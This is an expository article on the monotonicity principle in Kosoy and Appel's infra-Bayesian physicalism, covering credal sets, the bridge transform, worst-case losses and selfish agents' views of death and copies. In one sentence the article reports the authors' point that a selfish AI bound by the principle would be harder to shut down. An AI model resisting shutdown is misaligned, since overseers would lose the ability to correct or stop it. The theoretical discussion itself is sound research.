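# The monotonicity principle in infra-Bayesian decision theory: its assumptions and the alternatives to it

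## Beliefs as sets of probabilities, and choice by the worst case

The monotonicity principle is a constraint on preferences in infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason and choose when it is part of the universe it reasons about. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out the theory and derived the principle from it in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021). The agent in this theory cares about which computations the universe runs. It can count the running of a computation as good or neutral, but never as bad.

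This is hard to reconcile with what people want. The theory does not distinguish between a person and a faithful simulation of that person, so it treats a person in agony as a computation that the universe runs. Most people think the same universe would be better without that computation, but the agent cannot think so. It also cannot judge any world to be worse than no world at all. In reply to readers of the article, Kosoy accepted that the total destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome under the theory. In Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she called the principle "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework". A year after publication, she named the principle's conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory, but still considered the theory her best guess about how an agent should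 reason about a world it belongs to.

To understand the principle, readers need to know a way of choosing when probabilities are unknown and what it means for a universe to "run" a computation. The first idea is older, and it is easiest to explain with the example of an urn.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player chooses between a bet that pays 1 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and a bet that pays 1 if it is black. People tend to choose red. If both bets also pay on yellow, people tend to switch to the bet on black or yellow, because they know that sixty balls are one of those two colors.

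Daniel Ellsberg described this pattern in 1961, and no single probability distribution fits it. A player who prefers red in the first choice must think the probability of black is less than one in three. In the second choice, yellow adds the same probability of winning to both bets, so a player who prefers black must think the probability of black is more than one in three.

The contradiction disappears if a state of belief is represented by a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions ("convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, "closed" that it contains its own boundary). When only two outcomes are possible, a credal set is an interval, such as a chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.45. For the urn, it contains every distribution that gives red 1/3, black p and yellow 2/3 − p, with p anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The player has ordinary probabilistic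 uncertainty about whether the ball is red, but Knightian uncertainty (named after the economist Frank Knight) about whether it is black, because nothing singles out a value of p within its range.

In infra-Bayesianism, the player evaluates each act by its average payoff under the distribution in the set that is worst for that act, then chooses the act with the highest such value. Kosoy and Appel describe an imagined adversary, Murphy, who sees the chosen act and picks the distribution. Murphy can't affect a bet on red, which is worth 1/3, but can make a bet on black worth 0 by making all sixty balls yellow. When yellow also pays, Murphy can reduce "red or yellow" to 1/3 by making all sixty balls black, while "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 whatever Murphy does. The rule therefore favors red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", which are the usual choices.

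Murphy picks the distribution from which the ball is drawn, but not the ball itself. If the rule looked at the worst single outcome, every one of these bets would be worth 0, since each can lose. Murphy is only a name for a minimum in a formula, and the agent need not believe that anyone is trying to harm it.

The urn example uses payoffs, which the agent wants to be high. The physicalist theory uses losses, which the agent wants to be low, so the worst-case rule picks the act whose highest expected loss is lowest. If a lost bet counts as a loss of 1, the worst expected loss is 2/3 for red and 1 for black, so red still ranks above black.

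### Learning that the ball is not yellow

Suppose someone looks at the drawn ball and truthfully reports that it is not yellow. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set. The probability of red then ranges from 1/3 (if all sixty were black) to 1 (if all sixty were yellow), and the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. In the worst case, a bet on red is now worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0, so the player bets on red.

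That is fine if yellow would have paid nothing. If yellow would have paid 1, the player wanted black before the report and wants red after it, even though the player could have planned for the report. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. Kosoy explained the cause in an earlier interview with Filan. A plan that is best in the worst case often hedges between possible outcomes, and naive updating discards the outcomes that did not happen, along with the reason for the hedge.

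The infra-Bayesian update keeps a record of those branches. Call the event that the agent learns E, and let g be the utility that the agent would have had if E had not occurred. Write V[f, g] for the worst-case value, by the original set, of getting f if E occurs and g if it does not, with all utilities between 0 and 1. After learning E, the agent values f at

(V[f, g] − V[0, g]) / (V[1, g] − V[0, g]).

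The subtraction and the division only rescale the values, so that getting nothing is worth 0 and getting 1 for certain is worth 1. The agent's ranking of its options is determined by V[f, g], which still depends on what the agent would have received in the other branch.

In the first case, yellow pays nothing, so g = 0. A bet on red has V[f, g] = 1/3. V[0, g] is 0, and V[1, g] is the lowest probability of "not yellow", which is 1/3, so the bet is worth 1. A bet on black has V[f, g] = 0 and is worth 0. The value of 1 for red means that, before the draw, a bet on red has the same worst case as a bet that pays 1 on any ball that is not yellow, because Murphy can hold the expected payoff of either to 1/3. This is weaker than certainty that the ball is red.

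If g = 1 instead, V[0, g] is the lowest probability of yellow, which is 0, and V[1, g] is 1. The formula then reduces to V[f, g], which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black.

| Yellow would have paid | Bet on | Value before the draw | After "not yellow", Bayes' rule applied to each distribution | After "not yellow", infra-Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0 | black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
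| 1 | red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | black | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

In the last column, the two bets always rank in the same order as before the draw. This holds in general because, for a given g, the formula subtracts one constant from V[f, g] and divides by another, and neither step can reverse a ranking. (If the divisor is zero, the update is undefined, and nothing the agent could get under E affects the worst case.) When the set contains only one distribution, g cancels out and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule.

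A plain set of distributions cannot store this record, so Kosoy and Appel attach a constant to each member. After the update with g = 1, the member with parameter p has mass 1/3 on red and p on black, plus a constant 2/3 − p for the yellow branch, which did not happen. A bet on black then has value p + (2/3 − p) = 2/3 for every p, so Murphy gains nothing by making black rare. Sets of such pairs are one form of what the theory calls infradistributions. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in an online mathematics wiki, describes infradistributions as a generalisation of credal sets, which in turn generalise probability distributions.

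Kosoy told Filan that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent update rule, stated as an ordering of policies. She said the new parts were the mathematical form, the link to learning theory, and the application to problems in which something in the environment predicts the agent's choices.

### Why an agent would need sets

Infra-Bayesianism arose from a problem in the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act from reward. A Bayesian learner has a list of hypotheses, each assigning a probability to everything the learner might observe, and it shifts weight among them as evidence comes in. Standard results guarantee that its predictions converge on the truth if the true world is on the list. But the true world contains the agent itself and perhaps other agents just as complex, so it can hardly be on the agent's list.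 Kosoy calls this problem non-realizability.

Her usual example is an endless sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a simple pattern and the odd-numbered ones follow no pattern the agent could compute. A Bayesian must still assign probabilities to the odd bits, and may treat them as fair coin flips. If they in fact come up 1 only a third of the time, the agent may also fail to learn the pattern in the even bits. Kosoy warned Filan that this can happen when a learner has no correct hypothesis about the odd bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be the set of all distributions under which the even bits follow the pattern, with no constraint on the odd bits. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent gets at least the worst-case value over the set. Averaging over the set would lose that guarantee, because the average is a single distribution, which assigns definite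 probabilities to the odd bits.

An infra-Bayesian agent holds many hypotheses, each one a set, and gives each a probability. To value a plan, it works out the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages across hypotheses by their probabilities. Murphy can choose only among the possibilities a hypothesis leaves open, so the agent need not plan around the worst thing it can imagine. A hypothesis on which every plan does equally badly does not affect the comparison between plans. A hypothesis that puts a low ceiling on the chance of a stroke in the next minute can gain probability from evidence in the usual way, and the agent then plans accordingly.

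### From observations to computations

The theory so far still treats the agent and its environment as separate systems that exchange only actions and observations. Kosoy and Appel call this picture "cartesian", and physicalism is their attempt to do without it. One of their complaints is that a cartesian agent must describe the world from its own point of view. If a towel covers the agent's camera, for example, every pixel goes black. "Physics changes whenever all the pixels are black" is then a short and plausible hypothesis for the agent, because black pixels are a simple event in the terms it uses to describe the world. A physicist would find the hypothesis absurd, because the laws of nature make no reference to that camera.

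The other complaint, which bears directly on the monotonicity principle, is that the cartesian agent can assign value only to what it observes, whereas people care about things they will never see, such as the suffering of a stranger. A physicalist agent describes the universe from outside, but it can't simply attach value to physical states, because its hypotheses do not share a set of them. One hypothesis may describe the universe in terms of tennis balls, another in terms of atoms or quantum fields. To compare them, the agent would need to translate the physics of each hypothesis into the things that matter, and Kosoy and Appel argue that such translations bring back the problems physicalism was meant to solve.

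So they attach value to computations, which every hypothesis can share. A selfish agent's losses depend on whether the universe runs the agent's own program and on what inputs the program receives. Kosoy gave Filan the example of inputs from a warm bath and good food. An agent that wants diamonds picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition, and wants the universe to run computations that simulate a world with many diamonds in that theory. This agent values a simulated diamond as much as any other.

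A physicalist agent's beliefs are ultracontributions, which differ slightly from credal sets. A contribution on a finite set gives each element a non-negative mass, with a total of at most 1. Every probability distribution is a contribution. Assigning 1/3 to red and 0 to black and yellow is also a contribution, with 2/3 of the mass left unassigned. An ultracontribution is a non-empty, closed, convex set of contributions that also contains every contribution smaller than one of its members, meaning one that gives no element more mass than that member does. The expected loss under an ultracontribution is the highest expected loss under any of its members. When losses are never negative, adding the smaller contributions to the urn's credal set does not change the agent's choices, because removing mass cannot raise an expected loss and so the highest one stays the same.

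An ultracontribution includes smaller contributions to make "what if" questions easy. To consider the case in which a program returns 0, the agent keeps only the members of the set that assign no mass to any other output. If the belief were a single full distribution with some mass on each output, no members would remain. An ultracontribution always has some left, because it already contains what remains of each distribution after the excluded mass is removed.

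### Does anything compute 7×9?

The set Γ, called the computational universe, contains every candidate assignment of outputs to programs. Each element y specifies an output for every program on some finite list, including programs that never halt. The fictional outputs of those programs do no harm because the agent will never see evidence about them.

Suppose the list has only two programs. The first multiplies 7 by 9 and, for simplicity, can return only 62 or 63. The second tests whether a very large number is prime and returns 0 for no and 1 for yes. Γ then has four elements: (62, 0), (62, 1), (63, 0) and (63, 1). Suppose (63, 1) is the true one.

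Suppose someone somewhere in the universe has entered 7×9 on a working calculator, and nobody has tested whether the large number is prime. The display reads 63, and would have read 62 if the product had been 62. The state of the physical world therefore rules out the two elements that begin with 62 and leaves {(63, 0), (63, 1)}. This set is α, the realised facts, which here include the multiplication but not the primality test. If a computer somewhere also runs the test, α shrinks to {(63, 1)}. If nothing anywhere computes either, α is the whole of Γ. A smaller α therefore means that more facts are realised.

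A universe can also realise a fact about programs without realising any single program. A device that showed only whether the two outputs had the same parity would leave {(62, 0), (63, 1)}, which links the programs without revealing either result. α also does not record how many times a computation is run, so a second calculator working out 7×9 would not change it. This fits Kosoy's view that the number of copies of a computation has no clear meaning. For example, a machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors might count as one copy or as two.

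A universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. The bridge transform is the formal map that applies this test to a whole belief at once. For the test to work, the belief must allow at least two possible outputs. If the agent's belief already excludes 62, no α can contain an element that begins with 62, and the multiplication counts as realised even in an empty universe. Kosoy gave a reader the simpler example of 2+2, which the universe always counts as running. The theory therefore needs Knightian uncertainty about the outputs of programs, not just ordinary probabilities.

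### Two senses of monotonicity

A physicalist agent's loss is a function L(y, α) of what the programs output and which facts are realised, where y always belongs to α. Under the monotonicity principle, if α is contained in α′, then L(y, α) is at most L(y, α′). A smaller α means that more facts are realised, so with the outputs fixed, realising more facts can never raise the loss.

Kosoy illustrated the principle for a confused reader with an agent that has no memory and cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room. The universe may run the agent in neither room, only the red, only the green, or both. The principle requires "neither" to be the worst of the four (ties allowed) and "both" to be the best. It leaves open how red alone compares with green alone, so the agent may like red far more than green, but it cannot prefer red alone to red and green together.

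"Monotonic" also has an older, much less contentious meaning in decision theory, which infra-Bayesianism relies on too. If one act pays at least as much as another in every state, the agent must value it at least as highly. For example, a bet on "red or black" can't be worth less than a bet on red. Kosoy described this condition to Filan as part of the definition of an infradistribution. The worst-case rule satisfies it because raising an act's payoff in any state can't lower any of the averages from which Murphy picks the lowest.

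This ordinary axiom takes the payoffs as given and governs how a belief turns them into a value. The monotonicity principle restricts the payoffs, and it needs an order on the states, which comes from the inclusion of one α in another. The colours in the urn have no such order, so the principle doesn't apply to them, though the axiom still does.

An agent can satisfy the axiom and still break the principle. Suppose its loss is 1 if the universe realises a computation that amounts to a person in agony, and 0 otherwise. If the agony were twice as bad, the expected loss of any act would be at least as high as before, as the axiom requires. But adding the facts of that computation shrinks α and raises the loss, which violates the principle.

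## How infra-Bayesian physicalism produces the monotonicity principle

Infra-Bayesian physicalism derives the monotonicity principle from the way it determines which computations a universe runs, rather than assuming it at the start. Kosoy explained to Filan that a physicalist agent can be certain that the universe runs a program, but never certain that it does not. At most, the agent can have Knightian uncertainty about whether the program runs, and it evaluates that uncertainty by the worst case. If the agent would prefer the program not to run, the worst case is always that it runs, and nothing the agent does can change this.

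The formal argument has two parts. The first shows that beliefs about which computations are running always leave open the possibility that more are running. The second shows that the worst-case rule, applied to such beliefs, cannot take account of a preference for fewer computations to run. One small example illustrates both parts.

### One program and a faulty lamp

Suppose there is one program, and its output is either 0 or 1, so that Γ = {0, 1}. The physical world consists of a lamp that is either off or on. Kosoy and Appel write Φ for the set of physical states, which here has two elements. A faulty wire runs from the computer to the lamp, so the lamp gives only weak evidence of the output:

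| Output | Probability that the lamp is off | Probability that the lamp is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The agent knows these figures but has Knightian uncertainty about the output. Its joint belief about the output and the lamp is an ultracontribution, Θ. Murphy may choose any probability for output 0, and the lamp then behaves as the table describes. Θ contains every distribution this can produce, along with every smaller contribution, so no member of Θ gives any combination more mass than the table shows. For example, none gives "output 1 and lamp off" more than 0.35.

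The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For the two rows of the table it is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. Suppose the wire is dead with probability 0.7, in which case the lamp is off or on with equal chances. Otherwise the wire works, and the lamp is off for output 0 and on for output 1. For output 0, the lamp is then off with probability 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65, as in the table. By Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.5, 0.3 is the lowest probability of a working wire for which an account of this kind can match the table. Since the lamp depends on the output to this extent, one would expect a theory to conclude that this universe runs the program with probability at least 0.3.

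### The bridge transform

The bridge transform turns the belief Θ about outputs and physics into a belief Br(Θ) about triples (y, α, x), where y is the true output, α is the set of realised facts and x is the physical state. In the lamp example, α = {0, 1} means the universe does not run the program, while α = {0} or α = {1} means it does.

By Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.1, Br(Θ) contains every contribution θ that meets two conditions:

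- **Support:** θ puts mass only on triples in which y belongs to α.
- **Relabelling:** for every function s from Γ to Γ, pr χ s∗θ belongs to Θ.

The support condition means that physics cannot rule out the true outputs. The relabelling formula applies its operations from right to left. First, s∗ replaces each y with s(y) and leaves α and x unchanged. Then χ deletes the mass on any triple whose new y lies outside its α. Finally, pr drops α, which leaves a contribution on outputs and physical states alone. The condition is that the agent already regarded this contribution as possible.

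A contribution θ with mass on some α amounts to a claim that the physical world rules out only the outputs outside α. If the claim is right, swapping the true outputs for any others in α, while keeping the physical world fixed, should give something that still fits the agent's beliefs. If a swap gives something the beliefs rule out, the physical world did depend on the difference, and α was too large. The filter deletes the mass of swaps that lead outside α because they need no such test, since α already excludes the outputs that physics distinguishes from the true ones.

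Kosoy and Appel admit that this reading did not lead them to the definition, and say that most of its justification comes from its mathematical properties. For example, dropping α from Br(Θ) gives back exactly Θ, and applying the transform again to its own result about which computations run yields nothing new. These properties support the definition, but they do not show that it is the only reasonable one, and the monotonicity principle can be no more secure than the definition it comes from.

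In the lamp example, suppose θ represents the claim that the output is 0 and the universe does not run the program. All its mass then has α = {0, 1}, with 0.65 on "off" and 0.35 on "on". Now relabel 0 as 1. The new output still belongs to α, so the filter deletes nothing, and "output 1 and lamp off" has a mass of 0.65. This exceeds the table's limit of 0.35, which means the lamp is off too often for the output to have had no effect on it, so θ fails the relabelling condition.

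To repair θ, move the excess 0.30 to α = {0}:

| Triple | Mass | After relabelling 0 as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| output 0, α = {0}, lamp off | 0.30 | deleted by the filter |
| output 0, α = {0, 1}, lamp off | 0.35 | 0.35 on output 1, lamp off |
| output 0, α = {0, 1}, lamp on | 0.35 | 0.35 on output 1, lamp on |

The relabelled masses are now within the limits of 0.35 and 0.65 for output 1. Without relabelling, the masses add up to the row for output 0, so θ passes that test too. This θ assigns probability 0.7 to the universe not running the program.

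No member of Br(Θ) can give it more. If every output is relabelled as 1, all the mass on "not running, lamp off" passes the filter and moves to "output 1 and lamp off", which can hold at most 0.35. Relabelling every output as 0 gives the same limit for "not running, lamp on". The general result is Proposition 2.6: when the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output of a single two-output program, the highest probability that the universe does not run it is 1 minus the total variation distance. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I*, an appendix to Kosoy and Appel's article, proves the proposition using the construction in the table above.

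The lamp example also shows why ordinary probabilities cannot replace Knightian uncertainty, even when they exclude neither output. Suppose the agent gives each output a probability of 1/2, and someone has unplugged the lamp, which now goes on or off at random. In every member of Br(Θ) with a total mass of 1, the program still has to count as running, even though intuitively nothing in this world depends on it. If the program were not running, relabelling every 0 as 1 would double the mass on output 1, which would exceed the 1/2 that the belief allows.

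### Why the universe may always be running more

For the faulty lamp, the probability that the universe does not run the program is at most 0.7. The probability that it does run the program has no similar limit. If we attach α = {y} to each output y in any member of Θ, physics determines every output. A relabelling then either leaves y unchanged or moves it outside α, where the filter deletes its mass. The result is never larger than the original member, and Θ contains everything smaller than its members, so the result is also in Θ. Br(Θ) therefore always includes the possibility that the universe runs every program on the list.

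Among the members with a total mass of 1, the probability that the universe runs the program therefore ranges from 0.3 to 1. Unplugging the lamp lowers the minimum to 0 but leaves the maximum at 1.

Proposition 2.4 extends this from the case where everything runs to any case where more runs. Suppose θ is in Br(Θ), and we move some of its mass from a triple (y, α, x) to (y, α′, x), where α′ is a smaller subset of α that still contains y. The new contribution meets the support condition because y is in α′. For the relabelling condition, consider any function s. The moved mass survives the filter only if s(y) is in α′. Since α′ is a subset of α, any mass that survives would also have survived before the move, and it would have landed on the same output and physical state. So after any relabelling, the new contribution leaves at most as much mass at each point as the old one did. The old result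 was in Θ, and Θ contains every smaller contribution, so the new result is also in Θ. Both conditions hold, so the new contribution belongs to Br(Θ).

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* compresses this argument into an inequality. A contribution θ meets the relabelling condition exactly when, for every s and every function g of outputs and physical states with values between 0 and 1,

θ(1[s(y) ∈ α] · g(s(y), x)) ≤ Θ(g).

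The left side is the expected value under θ of a function that equals g(s(y), x) if s(y) is in α and 0 otherwise. The right side is the highest expected value of g under any member of Θ. If α shrinks, the function on the left can drop to 0 but cannot rise, so an inequality that held before still holds.

This proof starts from the fact that Θ is closed in the natural order and concludes that it is closed in the information order. In the natural order, a contribution is lower if it has less mass at every point, and Θ is closed in this order because it is an ultracontribution. In the information order, a contribution is also lower if its mass sits on smaller sets α. Formally, η is below θ in the information order if η(f) ≤ θ(f) for every non-negative function f that never falls as α grows. Kosoy proved that this is equivalent to being able to turn θ into η by moving mass to smaller sets and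 deleting some of it. Her proof uses a theorem about the maximum flow through a network.

Moving 0.35 of mass from α = {0, 1} to α = {0} lowers a contribution in the information order. The original and new contributions are not comparable in the natural order, because one point has lost mass and another has gained it.

The monotonicity principle comes from closure in the information order, which lets Murphy move mass to states in which the universe runs more computations. Murphy will do so if the agent assigns those states a higher loss. Closure in the natural order does not restrict what an agent can want, because it only lets Murphy delete mass, which, as with the urn, does not change the agent's choices when losses are non-negative.

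Closure in the natural order produces the monotonicity principle only because the bridge transform also admits every contribution that passes the tests. The later conservative transform starts only from the contributions that realise as little as possible. The bridge transform could hardly work without the natural closure. If Θ contained only full probability distributions, θ would fail the relabelling condition whenever the filter deleted anything. For any α smaller than Γ, some relabelling leads outside α and causes a deletion, so the only surviving contributions would be those on which the universe runs nothing.

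Kosoy and Appel also want this result because a description of the world may leave out small-scale features that depend on further programs. They want a more detailed description to narrow the agent's uncertainty about which programs run, and never to contradict the less detailed one. Kosoy told Filan that even quantum field physics might be a coarse summary of something finer, and that a physicalist agent can't rule out that the finer structure encodes many suffering people.

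### Why the agent cannot act on a wish for less

The agent can now unplug the lamp, leave it alone, or repair the wire so that the lamp always matches the output. It has a separate belief about outputs and physics for each act, and it compares the acts by their worst expected losses.

Suppose first that the agent wants the program to run, so its loss is 0 if the universe runs the program and 1 if it does not. This loss obeys the monotonicity principle. The worst case is the highest probability that the program does not run, which by Proposition 2.6 is 0.7 if the agent leaves the lamp alone. If the agent repairs the wire, the distance between the two distributions becomes 1 and the worst case falls to 0, so it repairs the wire.

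Now suppose the agent wants the program not to run, so its loss is 1 if the universe runs the program and 0 otherwise. Whichever act the agent chooses, Br(Θ) contains the possibility that everything runs, and the expected loss on that possibility is 1. This holds even if the agent unplugs the lamp, which is the commonsense choice because nothing in the world as described would then depend on the program.

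| Act | Distance between the two distributions | Highest probability that the program does not run | Worst expected loss if running is good | Worst expected loss if running is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug the lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave it alone | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Repair the wire | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Proposition 3.1 states the general result. For any loss L, define

L^max(y, α) = the highest value of L(y, α′) over all sets α′ that contain y and lie within α.

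L^max replaces the loss of each state with the highest loss the agent could suffer if the outputs stayed the same and the universe realised the same facts or more. It obeys the monotonicity principle because the maximum is taken over more sets when α is larger. It is also the lowest monotone loss that is nowhere below L, and in that sense the nearest to L. By the proposition, L and L^max have exactly the same worst-case value under a belief closed in the information order.

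*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that L and L^max have the same worst-case expected value. The proof starts with the member of the belief set that gives L^max its highest expected value, and moves the mass that this member puts on each pair (y, α) to the smaller set α′ where L is highest. The resulting contribution is still in the belief set because of the closure, and it gives L the same expected value that the original member gave L^max. So the worst case for L is at least as bad as the worst case for L^max. It cannot be worse, since L is never above L^max.

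In the lamp example, an agent that wants the program not to run has loss 1 at α = {0} and loss 0 at α = {0, 1}. At α = {0, 1} with output 0, L^max is the higher of these two values, 1. The same holds with output 1, so L^max is 1 everywhere. Because this loss is constant, it gives the agent no reason to prefer one act over another.

The agent can keep most of its preferences despite this. For example, the earlier agent with no memory, which cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room, might have a loss of 0 if the universe runs it only in the red room, 1/2 if in both, and 1 if only in the green room or in neither. If we ignore facts that link the two programs without revealing either, L^max raises the loss for "red only" from 0 to 1/2 and leaves the other losses unchanged. The agent still acts on its preference for red over green, but it can't act on its preference for red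 alone over red and green together.

Wanting fewer programs to run also need not interfere with the agent's other aims. Suppose there is a second program with its own faulty lamp, and the agent loses 0.6 if the first program runs and 0.4 if the second does not. If the agent leaves the second lamp alone, its worst expected loss is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. Repairing the second wire reduces this to 0.6. Nothing the agent does to the first lamp reduces it further, so the agent behaves as if it cared only about the second program.

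One can therefore give an agent any preferences about which computations run, but if those preferences violate the principle, the agent will make the same choices as one that obeys it. Because L and L^max lead to the same behaviour, Kosoy and Appel require losses to be monotone from the start.

Evidence cannot convince the agent that the universe does not run the program, because the original theory has no hypothesis in which it doesn't. The agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately and then averages the results by probability. Suppose it is 99% sure that someone has unplugged the lamp and gives the remaining 1% to a repaired wire. If running the program is bad, the worst expected loss is 1 under both hypotheses, so the average is 1 whatever the weights. If running it is good, the average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, and evidence makes a difference in the usual way.

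The order of these steps matters. Suppose the agent is unsure whether the wire is connected normally or the wrong way round, with probability 1/2 each. Under either hypothesis the lamp reveals the output, so the universe runs the program. If the agent averaged the two hypotheses first, the lamp would be off with probability 1/2 for either output, and the program would seem to have no effect on it.

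The argument becomes more complicated when the disvalued computations are the agent's own. In the full theory, the agent's choices are outputs of its program, and it evaluates a policy using only the pairs (y, α) consistent with that policy. If consistency depended on y alone, moving mass to a smaller α could not affect it, and Proposition 3.1 would apply to every policy unchanged. Kosoy and Appel's definition, which they call tentative, also depends on α, so that the agent takes no responsibility for copies of itself that someone runs with false memories. Under this definition, realising more facts about the agent's own behaviour can make a pair inconsistent with a policy, which limits Murphy's ability to shrink α. For those facts, L and L^max might not always agree. Facts that reveal nothing about the agent's behaviour do not have this problem, so the argument still applies to someone else's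 agony.

### Building a loss that obeys the principle

Kosoy and Appel also show how to turn more familiar goals into monotone losses. One of their examples is an agent that wants gliders in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid.

A patch of Game of Life history is a record of which cells are on and off in some region over some period, together with every earlier cell that could have affected them. The patch counts as real if the realised facts α settle each application of the rule within it and the results match the record. To find its loss in a given state, the agent works out a loss for each real patch by assuming the worst about the cells and times that the patch leaves out. It then takes the lowest of these losses.

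When α shrinks, all the real patches stay real and more may become real. Adding options can lower a minimum but never raise it, so this loss obeys the principle. Kosoy and Appel apply the same method to an agent that cares about its own experiences, which leads to their conclusions about death and copies.

The recipe also makes the agent ignore any history worse than the most favourable one. Suppose the universe computes one long history full of gliders, and then someone starts a separate computation of a history with none. The agent's loss stays the same because the glider-filled history is still the most favourable patch. It would stay the same even if the second history contained whatever the agent least wanted to exist.

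## The case for accepting the principle

The monotonicity principle implies that adding a history to the universe never makes the universe worse, whatever that history contains. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel said they were unsure how to interpret this. They listed four possible responses in rough order of plausibility, three of which keep the principle. They also argued that an AI that obeyed the principle would usually do little harm.

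### What a selfish agent has to accept

Kosoy and Appel's selfish agent starts with an ordinary loss function L(d), which gives a loss to every complete life d. A life is a sequence of actions and observations that runs up to a fixed time limit. In a physicalist universe, the agent must also know which parts of which lives the universe runs. Call a history "experienced" if the realised facts settle what the agent's program does at every step of it, and the actions in the history are the ones the program outputs. If X(y, α) is the set of experienced histories, the physicalist loss is

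L_phys(y, α) = the minimum, over histories h in X(y, α), of the maximum of L(d) over all lives d that begin with h.

This applies the recipe for gliders to lives, with the unlived part of a life replacing the cells that a patch leaves out.

Suppose a life lasts two days, each of which is pleasant or painful. The loss is 0 for two pleasant days, 0.5 for one of each and 1 for two painful days. If the universe does not run the agent, there are no histories to choose from, and the natural convention is to assign the loss of the worst life, which is 1.

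| What the universe runs | L_phys |
|---|---|
| One copy with two pleasant days | 0 |
| One copy with a pleasant day, then a painful one | 0.5 |
| One copy that dies after a pleasant day | 0.5 |
| One copy with two painful days | 1 |
| One copy that dies after a painful day | 1 |
| No copy | 1 |
| One copy with two pleasant days and another with two painful days | 0 |

A copy that dies after a pleasant day could have gone on to a life with a loss of 0 or 0.5, so its loss is the larger of the two, 0.5. The same reasoning applies to any history. The loss from dying is the maximum over all continuations, so for a given past, death is at least as bad as anything that could have followed.

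In the last row of the table, which covers copies, the agent's loss depends only on the best-off copy. The loss is the same as it would be if the copy with two painful days did not exist. Adding a copy with a different history cannot increase the loss, because it only adds another option to the minimum. Adding an exact duplicate changes nothing, because α does not record how often a computation runs.

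Kosoy and Appel chose the minimum, and they call their definition somewhat arbitrary. After publication, Kosoy told readers that one could instead add up a value for each program that the universe runs, but that the minimum seemed less extreme. The two rules differ in her example of an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. For the minimum, suppose the loss is 0.2 for a life in the red room and 0.6 for a life in the green room. For the sum, suppose the loss starts at 1 and falls by 0.5 if the universe runs the agent in the red room and by 0.1 if it runs the agent in the green room.

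| Rooms in which the universe runs the agent | Loss by the minimum | Loss by addition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 | 1 |
| Green only | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Red only | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both methods rank "neither" worst and "both" best, although the minimum produces ties. One reader asked whether the principle supplies a baseline to which the agent's own values are added. Kosoy replied that it is only an inequality, and the agent may have any loss function that satisfies it. A selfish agent can therefore give weight to copies other than the best-off one, but it can't rank death above a life that continues or count an additional copy as a harm. Kosoy and Appel point out that this would make a selfish AI harder to shut down.

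### No world is worse than none

The same restriction applies to unselfish agents. If the outputs of programs are held fixed, no world can have a higher loss than an empty one, because an empty world has the largest possible α. The worst outcome for an unselfish agent is therefore the destruction of everything it cares about, rather than its own death.

The agent can still rank a miserable world far below a happy one, because neither world has to realise all the facts that the other does. But it can't rank the miserable world below there being no world at all. It also can't object if someone creates a miserable world with no causal connection to the rest of the universe, because that only adds realised facts.

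### Where accepting the principle costs nothing

In many situations, the principle does not affect what the agent does. Kosoy and Appel prove that a physicalist agent with the loss L_phys gives every policy the same value as an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent does, if the agent is separate from its environment, lives one life of full length, and has an environment that does not react to what it would have done in other circumstances. They extend the result to agents that have a computer, provided the programs on it are not entangled with the agent itself. The principle therefore makes a difference only when the agent might die, have copies or care about computations other than its own.

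Decision problems that include a predictor are a harder case. The predictor simulates the agent to find out what it would do, and a selfish physicalist agent treats the simulation's experiences as its own, so it may count losses from events that happen only in the simulation. Kosoy and Appel suggest that the monotonicity principle could help here. If the predictor stops every simulation once it has its answer, the simulated copies die early, so they are not the best off and drop out of the loss. Kosoy and Appel left the details for future work.

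The loss L_phys is also sensible for worlds that the agent cannot influence. Kosoy told Filan in April 2022 that a physicalist agent can more or less ignore a world that does not contain it. Under L_phys, the loss in such a world is the same for every policy. A universe large enough to run the agent on almost every possible history also hardly affects the comparison between policies, because it contains the best of those histories under almost any policy. An agent that summed value over infinitely many copies of itself would have trouble comparing its options.

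These results are a reason to take the theory seriously, but they don't make its judgments about suffering more plausible. For that, Kosoy and Appel need to explain why people seem to have preferences that the theory rules out.

### Humans may not be physicalists

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel found it most plausible that perfect physicalists must obey the principle and that humans are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors did not need to see themselves as one part of the universe among others. People took centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special, and Kosoy later suggested that this is why science took so long to develop.

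On this view, a person may need what Kosoy and Appel call a "theory of epiphenomena", which a physicalist hypothesis leaves out. An example is a prediction of which of several copies "I" will turn out to be. Someone who believes such a theory can dread being the copy in pain even though another copy is doing well, and the loss L_phys does not account for that fear.

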